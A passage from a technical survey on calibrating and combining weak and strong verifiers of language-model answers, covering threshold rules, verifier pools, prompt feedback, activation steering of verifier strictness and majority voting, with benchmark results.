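Choosing the option with the lowest expected penalty for each score gives two thresholds. The system rejects when w is below 1/B, accepts when w is above 1−1/A, and runs the strong check in between. If a wrong acceptance counts as much as 10 strong checks (A = 10) and a false rejection as much as 4 (B = 4), the system rejects below 25% and accepts above 90%. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other use of the score gives a lower weighted total of strong checks and the two kinds of error.

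When mistakes do little enough harm, the middle region disappears, leaving a single threshold at w = A/(A+B). Setting A to r and B to d gives the revision rule again, because a missed error loses a possible repair and a false rejection risks damage.

A weak verifier can be calibrated without being useful. One that scores every answer at the solver's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but the system can't use its scores to decide which answers need a strong check. How many strong checks a weak verifier saves depends on how often its scores fall near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

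Because real scores are rarely calibrated, they also give an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts both thresholds during use:

1. Set a limit on each error rate, such as 15%, and start with two thresholds.
2. Use the thresholds to accept each answer, reject it or run the strong check.
3. Occasionally run the strong check on a clear case too. Otherwise the system would never learn about its wrong acceptances and false rejections.
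4. When the strong check finds a wrong answer, raise the upper threshold by 0.85 of a unit if the answer scored above it, and lower it by 0.15 if not. The threshold settles where 15% of wrong answers score above it.
5. When the strong check finds a right answer, lower the lower threshold by 0.85 of a unit if the answer scored below it, and raise it by 0.15 if not.
6. Make the adjustment larger for cases that had a small chance of being checked, so that each also counts for similar cases that went unchecked.

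The error rates provably stay near their limits for any questions, solver or verifier, but the guarantee is loose for short runs. If the system checks 10% of clear cases and uses a step size of 0.05, the 95% guarantee still allows the rate of wrong acceptances to exceed its limit by 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers. After 100,000, the margin is 3 points. Actual error rates were much closer to their limits on three difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark, ending between 4.3% and 5.3% when both limits were 5%.

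Kiyani and colleagues measured the savings on small Sudoku puzzles, where GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model scored it, and a program that knew the solution served as the strong check:

| Limit on each error rate | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
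| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks. Scores on those problems separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easy problems.

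Both strong checks had access to the correct answers, which a system working on new problems would not have. The error limits apply only to the average over all questions, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge, so the system could still reject far more than 5% of valid answers on one kind of problem.

### Choosing between several verifiers

Different weak verifiers may suit easy and hard questions. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend the method to a pool of verifiers, each with its own two thresholds. For each answer, their system picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have used few resources and agreed with the strong check. They prove that the error limits still hold, up to a margin that shrinks as the system is used, and that the average loss from choosing verifiers approaches that of the best single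 verifier.

In their experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and the system checked them one at a time. The pool contained two small Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With both limits set to 20%, the error rates were:

| Questions | α, 1.5B alone | α, 3B alone | α, pool | δ, 1.5B alone | δ, 3B alone | δ, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.5% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% |
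| Logic puzzles | 16.2% | 2.2% | 19.8% | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% |
| Trivia | 4.1% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Algebra | 46.4% | 56.4% | 11.1% | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

The pool stayed within both limits on all four sets. Its accuracy was 2.8 to 10.5 points higher than the better single verifier's on every set, even though it made more false rejections than either verifier alone on three of them. A false rejection only moved the system on to the next answer, so it was reasonable to accept a higher α in exchange for a much lower δ. The pool's total verification cost was also 2–10% below that of the cheaper alternative.

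It is less clear that choosing between verifiers produced these gains. The pool's scores also used how many of the five answers agreed, which the single-verifier method of Kiyani and colleagues does not. That could matter a great deal on MATH, where the weak verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The single verifiers also far exceeded the 20% limit on wrong acceptances, despite using an algorithm designed to enforce it. The MATH test had at most 2,000 answers, so the algorithm's guarantee may have been too loose to prevent this.

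### Making a written check stricter or more lenient

Many verifiers write an explanation and a verdict but give no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. One alternative is to tell the verifier how its judgments differ from experts'. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) did this with GPT-5-mini, which was too strict on steps from PRM800K. They told it in the prompt that it had marked 83.1% of steps as correct when 91.3% were, and that it was especially harsh on calculations, checks and later steps.

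On 1,000 new steps, the gap between the share GPT-5-mini marked as correct and the share the experts marked as correct fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points. The error counts can be calculated from the published accuracies and gaps. False rejections fell from 144 to 76 of the 916 valid steps, so α dropped from 15.7% to 8.3%. Missed errors rose from 66 to 67 of the 84 wrong steps, so δ stayed at about 80%.

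That is a large reduction in α for one more missed error, but the verifier is still poor. Of its 93 remaining rejections, 76 were false, so simple revision would lower accuracy. On equal numbers of valid and wrong steps, the verifier's accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback changes how strict the verifier is, but doesn't improve how well it tells valid steps from wrong ones. Their count of wrong steps includes those that annotators had marked "neutral", which may inflate δ.

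GPT-5-mini became stricter as solutions went on. In the first fifth of a solution, it approved slightly more steps than the experts did. In the last fifth, it approved only 59.9% of steps, although 92.1% were valid, so its α there was at least 35%. This supports the earlier concern that α could rise as a verifier has more to read, and suggests that a single threshold for a whole solution may be too strict near the end.

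Feedback can also overcorrect. GPT-5-mini's approval rate on a balanced set of web-browsing steps was already within 0.4 points of the true rate, but the same procedure pushed it 38.6 points away. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore skip the correction when the initial bias is small, and undo it if it doesn't help on new labelled steps.

A general instruction to be strict has less predictable effects. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou and colleagues compare a plain prompt with one that tells the verifier to recalculate and be "as critical as possible". They used ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. With the critical prompt, Qwen3-1.7B rejected 39.5% of correct solutions, up from 14.5%, while the share of errors it located rose only from 12.0% to 16.0%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved slightly on both measures.

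Zhou and colleagues then changed strictness by editing the verifier's hidden states, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They call missed errors "under-critical" mistakes and false rejections "over-critical" ones. Their hypothesis was that the verifier already leans towards a verdict at the blank line before it starts writing about a step. To test this, they:

1. Had the verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept those where it sometimes caught the error and sometimes accepted the solution.
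2. Recorded the hidden state at the blank line before the verifier discussed the wrong step.
3. Subtracted the average state before a missed error from the average state before a correct rejection. The difference is a "strictness" direction.
4. Added this direction to the hidden state at every blank line while the verifier checked new solutions.

They built a "leniency" direction the same way, from 500 correct solutions. At the best settings for Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strictness direction reduced under-critical mistakes by 33.3%, and the leniency direction reduced over-critical ones by 56.5%. Neither required retraining the verifier. The verifier's explanations changed along with its verdicts. In the earlier example with x + 44, the steered verifier redid the arithmetic and found x + 59.

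Applying one direction everywhere, like moving a threshold, reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The full method, VerifySteer, first uses a small trained classifier to estimate whether the solution is correct. It then steers towards strictness if the solution looks wrong, towards leniency if it looks right, and not at all in uncertain cases. It also skips a blank line if the hidden state there already points in the chosen direction.

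The table compares the same verifiers with VerifySteer and without steering. Hard2Verify contains solutions to recent competition problems, and FARE-20B is a model fine-tuned for evaluation. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four parts. In the last two columns, an error counts as missed if the verifier accepts the solution or places the error at the wrong step.

| Verifier and benchmark | Correct solutions rejected, before | After | Errors missed or misplaced, before | After |
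|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 39.5% | 31.2% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 16.8% | 16.4% | 39.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, Hard2Verify | 21.4% | 23.8% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 23.8% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 62.7% |

Steering reduced both kinds of mistake in three of the four cases, which changing the threshold alone could not do. The classifier adds information that the verifier wasn't using. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't apply it to a model available only as an online service.

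Zhou and colleagues rank methods by an F1 that gives correct and flawed solutions equal weight, which can favour a verifier that is less useful to the solver. On Hard2Verify, steering gave Qwen3-8B an F1 of 33.4, compared with 31.2 for a majority vote over eight separate checks. But steering rejected 23.8% of correct solutions, while the vote rejected only 7.9%. If a solver is right half the time, repairs every error the verifier locates and spoils every correct solution the verifier rejects, the vote would raise accuracy by about 5 points and steering would lower it by about 1.

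### When do repeated votes help?

The vote in that experiment removed almost two thirds of the false rejections but only reduced missed errors from 82.0% to 81.2%. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more likely on a single check. If each check has a 75% chance of accepting an answer, a majority of nine independent checks accepts it 95% of the time. That helps if the answer is right, but it also makes a convincing wrong answer harder to catch.

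Iyengar gives the exact condition under which voting lowers precision. When the system redraws, precision falls as the ratio δ/(1−α) rises. Write δₖ and αₖ for the error rates of a majority of k checks. Precision with unlimited draws is then lower with k checks than with one if

$$\frac{\delta_k}{\delta_1}>\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_1}.$$

Voting lowers precision if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, so a rise in wrong acceptances isn't enough by itself. In Iyengar's example, a solver is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% each pass 75% of the checks, and the rest each pass 5%. A single check accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and a vote over very many checks accepts 60%.

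The effect of voting on precision depends on how consistently each right answer passes the checks. If 90% of right answers pass every check and the rest fail every check, voting can't increase the number accepted, and precision falls from 56.1% to 50.0%. If every right answer instead passes each check 60% of the time, a vote over many checks accepts them all, and precision rises from 46.0% to 52.6%.

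Iyengar tested the condition by having eight language models judge answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a judge chosen at random for each check. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.052) and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.026), so the condition was narrowly met. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra checks neither helped nor did any real harm.

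On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine checks cut wrong acceptances by 25% and raised correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 sampled answers and by 4.8 points with 64. But the extra checks weren't always worth the compute. When a check took as much compute as a new answer, always using nine checks scored 3.8 points below the best mix of answers and checks, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it.

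Iyengar's condition concerns precision, so it applies to systems that redraw. For systems that revise, the opposite conclusion can hold. On MATH-500, voting lowered α from 6.9% to 4.5% while slightly raising δ. Under the simple revision rule with an ε of 10%, a single check would lower accuracy by 1.3 points, while a majority vote of nine checks would raise it by 0.6 points.

A system can also set its own threshold for how many judges must accept an answer, rather than using a simple majority. About a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers got votes from at least six of the eight judges, so requiring six votes would cut δ to about 33%. That would suit a system that can generate another answer with little compute, provided that enough right answers also get six votes.
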